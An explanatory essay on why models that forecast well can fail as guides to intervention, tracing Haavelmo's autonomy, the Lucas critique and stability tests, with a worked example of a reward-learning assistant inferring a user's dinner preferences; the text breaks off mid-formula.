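# Predictive accuracy versus structural invariance when models are used for intervention

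## What is the difference between predicting people's behaviour and intervening on it?

A model of human behaviour can forecast what people will do while their circumstances stay the same, and it can guide someone who plans to change those circumstances, such as a government considering a new tax. A model that forecasts very well may be useless or even harmful as a guide to intervention, because the change can undo whatever made the forecasts accurate. Economists have argued about this problem since the late 1930s, and engineers now face it with machines that infer what people want from their choices and then act on those inferences.

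In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo imagined testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tester presses the pedal to various depths, records the top speed at each, and plots a very accurate curve. A driver could hold a prescribed speed using only that curve. But Haavelmo would not advise anyone who wanted to understand cars to spend effort on it, because it doesn't explain the car's inner mechanism and holds only until some part of the car fails or changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction, by contrast, each describe how some part of the car works whatever happens to the other parts.

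### The vocabulary, on one car

A toy version of the car makes the terms exact. Suppose that pressing the pedal down by x millimetres produces a forward force of kx newtons, and that air and tyres push back with cv newtons at a speed of v kilometres per hour. The car settles at the speed where the two forces balance, so on a flat road

v = (k/c) x

These equations are a *model*, a simplified version of the real car. The numbers k and c are its *parameters*, whose values have to be estimated from measurements. If k = 60 and c = 20, then v = 3x, and a pedal at 30 millimetres gives 90 km/h. Haavelmo's tester, who knows no mechanics, finds the 3 directly by drawing a line through the readings. If new readings on the same road fall close to the line, the line has good *fit*, or predictive accuracy.

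The words "on the same road" matter. The flat surface, this engine and these tyres together make up a *regime*, a stable set of conditions under which the data arose, and an *intervention* is an action that changes those conditions. Pressing the pedal a little harder does not count, because the tests already covered a range of pedal positions. Swapping the engine does, and so does turning up a hill. (Haavelmo's own worry was the changed working part. The road was only his test condition, but a different road spoils the curve just as well.)

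Suppose a hill pulls the car back with 600 newtons, about the effect of a 4 per cent slope on a 1.5-tonne car. At 30 millimetres the engine still delivers 1,800 newtons, which leaves 1,200 to balance the resistance at 60 km/h. The tester's line still predicts 90. Until somebody drives up the hill, the figure of 60 is a *counterfactual*, an outcome under conditions that did not occur in the data. If the car is back on the flat and a worn part cuts k from 60 to 45, the true speed at 30 millimetres is 67.5 km/h, but the line again predicts 90. A mechanic who measures the new k can combine it with the old c and get the right answer, because engine wear does not affect the tyres or the air. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) states the general idea that when an intervention replaces one equation of such a system, all the others stay the same.

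The tester's rule v = 3x is a *reduced form*, a relation between observed quantities that doesn't describe what produces it. A parameter or relation is *invariant* under a class of interventions if it keeps its value when they are made. In the toy car, c is invariant to engine wear, and both k and c are invariant to hills, but the rule v = 3x is invariant to neither. A *structural parameter* is one that is invariant under the interventions being considered, so a parameter can be structural for some interventions and not for others. For example, k itself depends on fuel flow, gearing and much else, so a mechanic who plans to change the gears needs a model of how these determine k.

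Economists also use "structural" in a second sense. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, James Heckman (1999) applies the word to direct effects in the equations that describe behaviour, such as the effect of price on what buyers want to buy. Policy invariance is a separate property, which an equation has if the policy does not directly enter it. The two senses refer to the same parameters only when the policy leaves the behavioural equations unchanged.

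The tester could not have worked out k and c from the flat-road readings, however many there were. A car with k = 30 and c = 10 also obeys v = 3x, so its flat-road readings would be identical to the first car's. On the hill, though, the first car does 60 km/h and the second does 30. This is a failure of *identification*, meaning that the data, given the stated assumptions, allow more than one value of the parameter. Adding a single drive up a slope of known steepness would determine k and c, because it changes one part of the system in a known way.

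Heckman illustrates the same difficulty with a market. Every recorded price and quantity lies where the demand curve crosses the supply curve, so we can't identify either curve from these data alone. Tracing out one curve requires something that shifts only the other. For example, a bad harvest reduces what farmers supply without changing how much people like bread, so the crossing point moves along the demand curve and traces it out.

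Choosing among models by fit can remove factors that matter when conditions change. Haavelmo separated a factor's potential influence, the difference it would make if it varied, from its factual influence, the difference it made in a particular set of data. Slope has a large potential influence on a car's speed, but no factual influence in data from a flat road. A modeller using only those data would find that slope improved no forecast and would sensibly drop it. The shorter equation would fit the data equally well, but it could not explain the car's change in speed on the first hill. Haavelmo thought that economists, seeing data that looked simpler than their theories, routinely discarded the elements that would have explained later breaks in the relationships they had estimated.

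### From engines to people

People are more likely to mistake a predictive pattern for a causal explanation when it concerns human behaviour than when it is a chart of speedometer readings. In his Nobel lecture, *Econometrics and the Welfare State*, Haavelmo (1989) recalled a warning that his teacher Ragnar Frisch used to give students in Oslo. On the west coast of Norway, the number of flies and the number of tourists rise and fall together. An innkeeper could perhaps forecast bookings from the flies, but breeding more flies is probably not a good way to attract tourists.

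A less obvious case in the 1944 work is a simplified version of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's theory of interest and prices. When the interest rate is high, people save more and firms borrow less. Saving and investment are equal at the "normal" rate. If banks charge less than that, investment exceeds saving and prices rise. If they charge more, prices fall. So far, the theory describes how savers and firms respond to whatever rate the banks set.

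Now suppose that for some years the banks raise the interest rate whenever investment runs ahead of saving, to protect their liquidity, and lower it when investment falls behind. Prices and interest rates then rise and fall together. Within the model this relation is exact, so an observer who fitted it could forecast prices very well for as long as the banks kept this habit. But a central banker who relied on the same relation and held the interest rate below the normal rate to bring prices down would push them up, because the fitted relation has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of that intervention. You can't see this from the algebra of the relation. Haavelmo insisted that no formal method can pick out the equation to trust, and that the choice depends on knowing, or guessing, which relation would stay stable if someone acted on it.

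Haavelmo called this property *autonomy* and credited it to Frisch. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, dates the concept to around 1930. In his 1938 memorandum *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, Frisch objected that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had more or less taken for granted that the equations he had fitted to business-cycle data were of the same nature as the relations of theory. According to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, economists then largely neglected the idea until Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of policy evaluation made it a major concern again.

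### A machine that watches and then acts

A phone assistant that helps its user order dinner can both predict behaviour and intervene on it. For the first hundred evenings it only watches. The app lists pasta first and soup second, and the user orders pasta on 73 evenings and soup on 27. After that, the assistant decides which dishes the app lists and in what order. It has become a *reward learner*, a system that infers from people's behaviour what they want and then acts to bring it about. While it watches, it only needs to predict what the user will order. Once it arranges the list, it is intervening on the conditions that produced its data.

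The assistant sees the user's orders but never observes what the user wants. To infer wants from orders, it needs an *observation model*, an assumed rule that links what a person wants to what the person does. Much commercial AI training depends on such a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two chatbot answers is better, then train another model to give each answer a score, or reward, that accounts for those judgments. As Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, the scores depend on the assumed relation between hidden reward and stated preference.

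The usual assumption is the Boltzmann, or softmax, rule, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and traces to work by Duncan Luce in 1959. Each option gets a weight that rises exponentially with its value to the person, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total weight:

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

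V(a) is the value of option a, the sum is over all available options b, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If pasta is worth 1, soup is worth 0 and β = 1, the weights are 2.72 and 1, so the probability of choosing pasta is 2.72/3.72, or 73 per cent. With β = 0 the user would choose at random, and with β = 3 they would choose pasta 95 per cent of the time. The rule thus allows for mistakes but makes serious ones rarer than minor ones.

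A reward learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. If people order pasta 73 times in 100, it estimates that the reward for pasta exceeds the reward for soup by 1, provided that β is 1. If β were 2, a gap of one half would produce the same orders. The choices determine only the product of β and the gap, much as the flat road determined only the ratio of k to c.

That ambiguity is fairly harmless if the assistant only needs to know which dish ranks higher. The order of the list creates a worse one. Suppose the user likes the two dishes equally but tends to choose whichever is listed first, so that the top position adds 1 to a dish's value. With pasta listed first, the formula again gives it 73 per cent. Taste and position therefore explain the hundred evenings equally well. If soup were listed first, the taste explanation would still predict pasta on 73 per cent of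 evenings, while the position explanation would predict it on 27 per cent. An assistant that settled on the taste explanation would naturally keep pasta at the top, so its forecasts would stay accurate and it would have no occasion to discover that it had misread its user.

The assistant can also change the options by adding one. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their values, so adding a third option cannot change it. Luce called this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the assistant adds a second pasta, nearly identical to the first and also worth 1. The predicted probability of soup falls from 27 per cent to 16, and each pasta gets 42 per cent. A real user who wanted soup on about a quarter of evenings would presumably still want it that often and split the other evenings between the two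 pastas. Pitis accepts that the property fails for similar or redundant options. Data from a hundred evenings with two dishes cannot test the property, because it does not constrain choices between only two options.

It is also not obvious that β stays constant. Developers typically assume it does, and Horter and colleagues object that this treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise, when people err in systematic ways that depend on the context. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that the Boltzmann rule describes someone who does not consistently choose the best option, and does not by itself describe someone who is still finding out which option is best. A user may well still be finding this out in the first month with a new restaurant.

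Anyone building an assistant or advising a central bank has to choose between acting on the model that was most accurate under past conditions and acting on the one whose parameters will stay the same after the action. Heckman treats the tension between accurate description and counterfactual analysis as a lasting legacy of the research that grew out of Haavelmo's work. The second option requires finding those stable parameters, and Heckman judges economists' record at this to be "at best, mixed". The data have yielded few stable structural parameters, while looser statistical models have described the same data better. Similarly, a mechanical model of a car with a wrong parameter value can predict speed less accurately than a line fitted to past throttle and speed readings. A driver loses nothing by relying on that line as long as the road stays flat and the car doesn't wear.

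## Why did Lucas say that a good forecasting model cannot evaluate a policy?

Haavelmo warned that an equation can fit past data perfectly and still fail when somebody acts on it, but he did not say which equations would. In the 1970s Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave economists a reason to expect that many of the equations they cared about most would fail. Those equations describe the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend partly on what they expect government policy to be. If the policy changes, sensible people will decide differently, and the equations that described their old decisions will stop holding.

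In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas directed this argument at the large statistical models that forecasters had built of the American economy. He did not dispute their forecasts, which he expected to keep improving, but he claimed that simulations run on these models could "in principle, provide no useful information" about what a different policy would do. He thought that Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight had already implied most of his argument.

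### Why good forecasts are no defence

Lucas wrote the standard method as one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including output, prices and unemployment; x(t) is the set of outside influences on it, including tax rates and the money supply; and e(t) is the random shocks. The economist chooses the form of F in advance and estimates the numbers θ (theta) from past data. To evaluate a policy, the economist writes down a future path for the tax rate, includes it in x, runs the equation forward and compares the result with the results for other paths. The comparison is valid only if θ is the same whichever path the government picks.

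If θ is fixed, good forecasts support the policy simulations. A model that keeps forecasting the next quarter accurately must have F and θ about right, so it should also be about right over twenty years under a different tax. The forecasters' success therefore looked like evidence for their policy advice.

But the forecasters did not behave as if θ were fixed. If it were, more data would always improve the estimate, and years with extreme conditions would improve it most. Yet forecasters rarely checked their equations against the annual figures for 1929 to 1946, which cover the Depression and the war. They re-estimated their equations often, but the estimates did not converge. When an equation had predicted too high for several quarters in a row, they lowered its intercept by the average miss before issuing the next forecast. With these adjustments, the Wharton model's forecasts beat the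 ones its published equations would have given. Lucas thought it would be foolish to stop adjusting, but he argued that forecasters who succeeded by repeatedly changing θ could not cite that success as evidence that θ is fixed.

He borrowed a better description of their practice from Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, who let θ wander:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ξ(t+1)

where ξ is a fresh random step each period. Suppose one of the numbers in θ takes steps with a standard deviation of 0.01 a quarter. A forecaster who knows its present value will typically be wrong by about 0.01 next quarter. After 100 quarters the typical error is 0.1, after 400 it is 0.2, and it grows without limit. The same model can then forecast the next quarter very well and be worthless for simulating the next few decades.

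### Why the parameters move

Good forecasts don't prove that θ is stable. Lucas argued that θ changes because it contains people's beliefs about the future. A firm can't work out how many machines to buy without some view of what future taxes will be. When an economist estimates how firms respond to taxes, the estimate reflects whatever view the firms held at the time. An economist who keeps θ fixed while simulating a new tax rule is therefore assuming that firms would hold the old view under the new rule.

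Lucas's simplest example was consumer spending. Suppose that people spend a constant share of the income they expect over the long run. They can't observe that income, so they infer it from their past earnings. Muth had shown that when earnings combine lasting shifts with temporary ups and downs, the best forecast is a weighted average of past earnings, with recent years counting most. The weights depend on how large the lasting shifts are relative to the temporary ones. If the two have equal yearly variance, the latest year gets a weight of 0.62. An economist who fits spending to past incomes will recover these weights and forecast well.

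If the government adds random bonuses and levies that double the standard deviation of the passing part of income, the latest year's income becomes a poorer guide to the future, and its weight in Muth's formula drops to 0.39. The old equation then overstates how strongly people react to a good year for as long as the policy lasts. Some errors do fade. If the government announces a permanent payment, people raise their spending at once, while the fitted equation predicts a gradual rise that matches their actual spending after some years.

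### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit refunds firms part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated in 1967 how much extra investment such credits produce, and Lucas treated their study as the best work of its kind. But they assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. Governments that use a credit to fight a recession want firms to expect it to end soon, so that firms buy equipment sooner.

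Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and the credit is 10 per cent. The machine is made up, but the other figures are the ones Lucas took from Hall and Jorgenson: capital costs firms r = 0.14 a year, and equipment loses d = 0.15 of its value each year. Having the machine for one year costs its price plus a year's interest, minus its value at the end. A year-old machine is worth 85 per cent of whatever buyers then have to pay for a new one.

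If there is no credit and the firm expects none, owning the machine for a year costs $114,000 − $85,000 = $29,000. A permanent credit cuts the price of a new machine to $90,000 both now and next year. The firm then pays $102,600 with interest and has a machine worth $76,500 at the end, so the year costs $26,100. The credit saves the firm $2,900, because the lower resale value cancels most of the gain on the purchase.

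If the credit is available this year and certain to be gone next year, the firm still pays $102,600, but its machine will be worth $85,000 next year because buyers will then get no refund. Using the machine for the year costs only $17,600. If there is no credit this year but the firm knows one will arrive next year, it pays $114,000 for a machine that will then be worth $76,500. Using the machine for the year costs $37,500, so the firm has a strong reason to wait.

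| What firms expect | Year's cost without the credit | Year's cost with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit, once introduced, is permanent | $29,000 | $26,100 | $2,900 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30,700 | $17,600 | $13,100 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37,500 | $17,600 | $19,900 |

In Lucas's model the amount of equipment that firms want falls in a straight line as this yearly cost rises, so the effects on investment stand in the same proportions as the differences in the last column. (A tax on profits would scale all three equally.) Call the rate of the credit ψ. Let q be the chance that a credit starts next year if there is none now, and p the chance that an existing credit continues. The difference between a year with the credit and a year without it is then

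ψ [1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)]

for each dollar of equipment. With p = 1 and q = 0, which is a permanent credit that nobody saw coming, the bracket reduces to r + d, or 0.29. With p = 0 and q = 1 it is 2 + r − d, or 1.99, which is about seven times as much. With p = 0 and q = 1/5 it is 1.31, about four and a half times as much.

An economist who estimated the effect of credits that firms thought were permanent, and then used the estimate to plan a temporary one, would therefore be wrong by a factor of several. Lucas didn't trust the exact multiples, because he had assumed that firms adjust fully within a year. He thought a more realistic delay would lower the 4.5 somewhat. The multiples also don't measure what happens when a country that has never had a credit adopts an on-and-off one. The prospect of a credit raises the cost of buying in the years without it, from $29,000 to $30,700 in the middle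 row, so firms invest less in those years.

Lucas wanted to replace the old method with one based on quantities that stay the same when the policy changes. In the example, firms' response to the credit depends on p and q, but r, d and the customers' demand curve do not. Anyone who knows those three can work out the response for any p and q, including a pattern that no government has tried, much as the mechanic who knows k and c can work out a car's speed on a new hill.

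### The Phillips curve

The policy question behind the paper was whether a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. A. W. Phillips had found in 1958 that British wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and the big American models contained a similar relation between prices and output. Simulations on those models consistently implied that permanently higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment.

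Lucas built a small economy in which the relation appears in the data and the bargain doesn't exist. Each seller sees the price in their own market but not the general price level. When that price is higher than expected, demand for the seller's goods may have risen, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may have risen, which is not. The sensible guess splits the surprise according to how much each kind of movement usually contributes. If the variance of prices between markets is τ² and the variance of the general price level around its expected value is σ², sellers treat the share

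s = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

as a real change in demand, and raise output by β times that share of the surprise. Adding up all the sellers, output departs from its normal level by sβ times the unexpected part of inflation.

Suppose that sβ is 0.5 and that inflation has bounced unpredictably around an average of 2 per cent. In years with 4 per cent inflation, output has been 1 per cent above normal, and in years with none it has been 1 per cent below. An economist who fits a line gets

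output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

and the line holds for as long as the average stays at 2. A government that reads it as a menu will aim for 4 per cent every year and expect output to stay 1 per cent higher. Once sellers have come to expect 4 per cent, the intercept is −2 and the gain is zero. The slope isn't safe either. If τ² and σ² start out equal, s is one half, but an erratic policy that doubles the standard deviation of the general price level cuts it to one fifth. The same surprise then brings out 60 per cent less extra output, because sellers have learned that a high price usually means inflation.

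Economists tested whether the trade-off was real, but their tests had the same problem. If there is no lasting trade-off, each extra point of expected inflation must add a full point to actual inflation. Nobody had good data on expectations, so the testers assumed that people expect a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that add up to one. According to Vansteenberghe's *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Robert J. Gordon used this method in 1970, got 0.45 of a point instead of 1, and concluded that the trade-off was permanent. Thomas Sargent explained why this doesn't follow in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* (1976). If typically only 0.45 of a rise in inflation lasted into the next period in the sample, sensible people would have expected only that much. They could have passed on all the inflation they expected and still produced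 Gordon's number. If a government then made inflation persistent, people would change the weights they use, and the apparent trade-off would disappear.

According to Lucas and Sargent's *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, the models of the late 1960s implied that the United States could combine 4 per cent inflation with 4 per cent unemployment indefinitely. Policy in the 1970s did lean towards inflation, but average unemployment was the highest since the 1930s, when on those models it should have been the lowest since the 1940s. Lucas and Sargent took this as a decisive test, and it certainly counts against the models. It is weaker evidence for their account of what went wrong, because there was also a huge rise in the price of oil that decade.

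### Two models that no forecast can tell apart

One might hope to settle such disputes by seeing which model forecasts better. In *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975), Sargent proved that this can be impossible even with unlimited data. A small numerical version shows how it happens. Let y be the departure of output from its trend and m the departure of money growth from its average. Suppose that the central bank tightens a little after a boom, with some randomness ε:

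m(t) = −0.2 y(t−1) + ε(t)

One economist believes that only unexpected money matters:

y(t) = 0.6 y(t−1) + [m(t) − expected m(t)] + u(t)

Another believes that all money matters:

y(t) = 0.8 y(t−1) + m(t) + u(t)

People who know the bank's rule expect m(t) to be −0.2 y(t−1). Substituting this into the bracket turns the first equation into the second. The two economists will therefore make the same forecast and the same error every period, so forecasts made under this rule cannot be used to tell which economist's equation is better.

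The two equations have completely different implications for what the bank should do. Under the second, a rule of m(t) = −0.8 y(t−1) would cancel the momentum of booms and slumps and leave only the shocks u. Under the first, people would anticipate every move and the rule would cancel nothing. The variance of output would be 1.56 times that of u, the same as if the bank kept money growth constant. Sargent showed that, under very general conditions, both kinds of model exist for any pair of series that an economy produces under a single policy rule. Those series therefore cannot show which kind is right, just as the flat-road readings could not distinguish two different cars.

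Telling the competing equations apart takes a change in the policy rule. Sargent and Salih Neftci found signs of such a change in American monetary policy around 1965, and the equation in which only surprises matter held up better across it, though Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular". *Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism using Structural Breaks* (Beyer and Farmer, 2003) turned the idea into a method. When the central bank's rule shifts and the private sector's equations do not, the shift helps to identify those equations, much as a bad harvest helps to identify the demand curve for bread by shifting supply. But Beyer and Farmer could not identify how inflation and unemployment affect each other from a shift in the bank's rule alone.

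### What the argument needs

Lucas closed with a short deduction. The equations of an economic model consist of people's best decision rules. Those rules change when the things people have to forecast start to behave differently. Hence any change in policy will systematically change the equations. His replacement for the standard framework makes the dependence explicit:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

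A policy is now a rule G with settings λ, such as the p and q of the tax credit, and η is the random part of government action. The economist has to estimate θ as a function of λ, which is much harder than estimating a single value of θ.

For this to work, people must know the policy, or at least have learned it. Lucas denied crediting them with unnatural powers of insight. He said only that an outsider can predict their response when there is reason to think both see the future in the same way. People's expectations must also respond to the policy. If firms kept believing that every tax credit was permanent whatever the government did, Hall and Jorgenson's figures would be right for temporary credits too. Finally, something that underlies people's decision rules must stay the same when the rules change. In the Phillips curve example that is mainly β, which depends on how easily producers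 can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Lucas expected β to be "reasonably stable" over time and between similar economies. He offered no evidence for this, and economists have since questioned whether tastes are that steady.

The argument doesn't establish how much θ will move after a given policy change. The tax credit shows that it can move a lot, but Lucas chose that example, and his premises would still hold if most real policy changes barely shifted θ. Forecasters who cared only about the next few quarters could reply that people learn slowly. Lucas answered that some changes take effect at once. For example, if the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people will pay much of it out of savings, and the ratio of spending to after-tax income will jump. Economists still use the slow-learning reply for small changes. *Evidence-Based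 Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that people would notice if a central bank kept surprising them in the same direction, but notes an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that a modest enough change may go undetected for a long time.

Lucas admitted that policies nobody foresees are harder to evaluate. If a government changes course through a series of unannounced decisions, people will find out gradually, perhaps noticing at first only that things have become less predictable. He thought that neither his own framework nor any other could forecast the resulting changes in behaviour. Much of what governments do falls into this category, including the American tax credit of 1962. He did not think anyone could calculate its effect accurately without knowing what firms had believed about such a new kind of measure. He concluded that policy makers who want to predict how citizens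 will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He claimed to have shown only that economists can't predict the effects of case-by-case judgment, not that fixed rules work better.

### From a critique to a recipe

Many later economists took Lucas's paper as instructions for building models. If decision rules shift with policy but tastes and technology don't, they reasoned, a model should start from tastes and technology and derive the decision rules from them. Economists call this giving a model microfoundations. *Economic World Model* (2026) still describes Lucas's paper as having strengthened the case for such models.

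Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* traces how economists came to treat this advice as a guarantee. (Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, or DSGE, models are the family of microfounded models that central banks now use.) In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built a model of the business cycle that contained no government policy. They argued that it could nevertheless predict the effects of policy rules, because its parameters described only preferences and technology and would therefore not change. Thirty years later, economists at the Bank of Israel described their own model as "immune" to Lucas's criticism because it was microfounded.

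Lucas's argument implies that decision rules will change when policy does, but it doesn't establish that a parameter labelled a "preference" will stay fixed. Beth Ingram and Eric Leeper objected in 1990 that, if policy does affect private behaviour, parameters chosen to fit a model without policy must have absorbed some of policy's effects, and so will shift when policy changes. Many DSGE models, for example, assume that each firm gets to change its prices with a fixed probability each quarter. Real firms would surely reprice more often if inflation reached 20 per cent, so that probability, like the slope of the Phillips curve, is not a constant.

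Lucas and Sargent had themselves said that whether a model is structural is "an empirical, not a theoretical" question. They added that if the old models' parameters had stayed stable when policy changed, there would be good reason to doubt the theoretical objections. David Hendry and John Muellbauer made the corresponding point about the new models in 2018. Deriving an equation from optimal choice doesn't guarantee that it will survive a change of policy, and some equations without such a derivation do survive.

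## How large must a change be before a fitted model breaks?

Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy does, but his argument doesn't determine by how much. The size of the change depends on how far the policy moves and how strongly people's decisions depend on their expectations about it. If the change is tiny, equations fitted under the old policy remain usable.

*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) varies both in a small model of an economy. Households and firms in the model give some weight to the past and some to rational forecasts, and the central bank sets the interest rate by a rule. A gentle rule raises the rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation and by 0.5 points for each per cent that output exceeds its normal level. An aggressive rule raises it by 2.5 and 1.0 points respectively. The table gives the weight on last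 period's output in the equation that predicts this period's output.

| How much people look ahead | Gentle rule | Aggressive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Modestly | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| A great deal | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Extremely | 0.65 | 0.37 |

If people never look ahead, the rule makes no difference. The second and third rows cover most of the range that estimates support, and in those rows the weight moves by 0.04 or 0.08. Rudebusch thought the last row implausible. The shifts also grow if output responds more strongly to interest rates. When Rudebusch doubled that response, the last row became 0.55 and 0.13.

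### A test that can refute but not confirm

In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard gave economists a way to look for such shifts. The inputs of a predictive equation are *super exogenous* if economists can estimate the parameters they care about from that equation alone, and those parameters stay the same when the process that generates the inputs changes. To test this, an economist finds a date when the inputs began to behave differently and compares the estimates from before and after.

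An economist could apply this test to the spending equation from Lucas's paper. If the government makes incomes more erratic, Muth's formula implies that the weight on the latest year's income falls from 0.62 to 0.39. If data from before and after the change show that the weight fell, the equation is not invariant to that kind of change. If the weight stayed at 0.62, the equation passes, and that would be evidence against Muth's account of how people forecast their incomes.

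Passing a test of super exogeneity establishes much less than failing one. In a passage that Vansteenberghe quotes, Engle and his co-authors wrote that super exogeneity can be refuted for past changes, but that for all changes it "must remain a conjecture until refuted", since all changes include those nobody has yet made. An equation that survived a rise in inflation from 2 to 4 per cent could still fail at 20. The test is uninformative if the inputs behaved the same way throughout the sample, so a coefficient that stayed constant for thirty years under one policy is no evidence of invariance.

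Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, pointed out that a backward-looking equation can pass a stability test either because the policy barely changed or because people do forecast with a fixed formula. Only the second reason would reassure someone planning a bigger change.

### Did the American equations break?

The Federal Reserve appears to have changed its behaviour around 1979. John Taylor's estimates, which Rudebusch used, suggest that it raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. Several economists tested equations fitted to earlier behaviour and found them fairly stable, although Lucas's argument implies that they should have shifted.

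Rudebusch tried to explain this with artificial data from an economy where the critique is true by construction, and where people have rational expectations and immediately recognise and believe a new rule. In each of 5,000 artificial histories, the central bank follows one rule for 30 years and another for the next 30. He fitted a popular backward-looking model to each history and ran a Chow test, which checks whether the coefficients in the two halves differ by more than chance. He set the test to give a false alarm in about 5 per cent of histories with no change. When the rule had changed and people looked ahead, the median detection rate was 6 per cent and the highest was 15.8 per cent. Even when he more than doubled the sensitivity of output to interest rates, the highest rate was 45 per cent.

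These rates support two opposite conclusions. A test that detects real shifts 6 per cent of the time and reports nonexistent ones 5 per cent of the time is nearly useless, so the published findings of stability prove little. Jesper Lindé argued in 2001 that a super exogeneity test cannot show whether the Lucas critique matters in small samples. In his own simulations, the fitted equations shifted significantly. Rudebusch concluded instead that the shifts are small, because the average coefficients barely differed between policy rules. He added that tests of this kind do detect breaks in the Fed's own rule. He also objected that Lindé's artificial economy reproduces real fluctuations poorly, and that its central bank follows a money supply rule that is hard to interpret for much of the period.

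Since the two agree that the test seldom detects anything, Rudebusch's case rests on the coefficients, and whether their shifts are small depends on what you measure them by. In one of his plausible models, the coefficients on past inflation sum to 0.90 under one rule and 0.72 under another. He called such variation modest, and the paths looked much alike when he traced shocks through the complete model, with the central bank reacting. But the difference would matter to someone planning how long to fight inflation. If output stays at its normal level after a one-point burst of inflation, the extra inflation, including the burst, eventually totals 10 points with a sum of 0.90 but only 3.6 with a sum of 0.72.

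His simulations also left out two things that may matter a lot. The first is an unstable policy rule. In Taylor's estimate for the earlier period, interest rates rise by only 0.81 points for each point of inflation, which makes the artificial economy unstable, so the simulations used 1.1 instead, and 2.1 rather than 1.53 for the later period. On one interpretation of the 1970s, however, the Fed did follow an unstable rule until inflation got out of control. The second is changes in the equations' intercepts, which he ignored although he accepted that a lower inflation target would shift them. In Lucas's Phillips curve, the shift in the intercept caused most of the failure.

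Estrella and Fuhrer used American data from 1966 to 1997 to compare a backward-looking model of inflation and output with forward-looking ones, in which inflation and output depend on their own expected future values. The backward-looking equations explained 81 per cent of the variation in inflation and 90 per cent of the variation in output, while the forward-looking ones explained essentially none. Estrella and Fuhrer then split the data at 1979 to test whether each model had shifted. For the backward-looking model, chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one they found 35 per cent of the time. For the simplest forward-looking model, the probability was about one in a hundred trillion. For a version with persistent shocks it was 0.15 per cent, so that model also failed the test.

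Two findings make this result less damning. The simplest model failed only because of its intercepts. When these were allowed to change, the test no longer rejected the model, because changes are hard to detect in a model that explains so little. The backward-looking model also failed when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break instead of fixing the date in advance, with a p-value of about 0.02 for a break in 1983. They concluded that no model is strictly invariant to policy, and that economists should test every model for stability before using it to analyse policy.

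Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that the critique had been visible all along in the Phillips curve, whose estimated slope has flattened over the decades. As Vansteenberghe reports their argument, the estimated slope changed because the central bank changed its rule.

A made-up example shows how this can happen while the true effect of output on inflation stays the same. Suppose that inflation is always half the output gap plus a cost shock, such as a jump in the oil price. Let d be the shock to demand and u the cost shock, unrelated to each other and equally variable. If the central bank ignores cost shocks, the output gap is d, and a regression of inflation on the gap finds the true slope, 0.5. Now suppose the bank pushes output down by one point for every point of cost shock:

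output gap = d − u

inflation = 0.5(d − u) + u = 0.5d + 0.5u

Demand shocks move output and inflation together, cost shocks move them in opposite directions, and the effects cancel exactly, so the regression slope is zero. Each extra point of output would still add half a point to inflation, but an economist might conclude from the regression that the central bank could let output boom without causing inflation.

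This effect can't occur in Rudebusch's artificial economy, because inflation there responds to the previous quarter's output, and the bank can't have adjusted that output to a cost shock that hadn't yet happened. That may be part of why he found so little. A flatter estimated slope doesn't prove McLeay and Tenreyro right, though, since the true slope may also have fallen.

### Changes that people don't notice

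From 1982 onwards, Christopher Sims objected to how Lucas had framed policy. In Lucas's examples, the government switches permanently to a new rule that nobody had thought possible. But governments change course repeatedly, and people know it. Sims thought it more sensible to assume that people assign probabilities to a range of rules and treat an apparent switch as one more draw from that range.

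An equation fitted to years when the tax credit came and went with fixed probabilities describes how firms respond under those probabilities, so it should also work the next time the credit appears. It will break if the government changes the probabilities.

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, turned this into a criterion. They separated an intervention's direct effects, which occur while people's beliefs about the prevailing policy stay fixed, from its expectations-formation effects, which occur because those beliefs change. A fitted model captures only the direct effects. To judge whether that is enough, the forecaster computes

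Z = Σ C(s) e(K − s) / √Σ C(s)²

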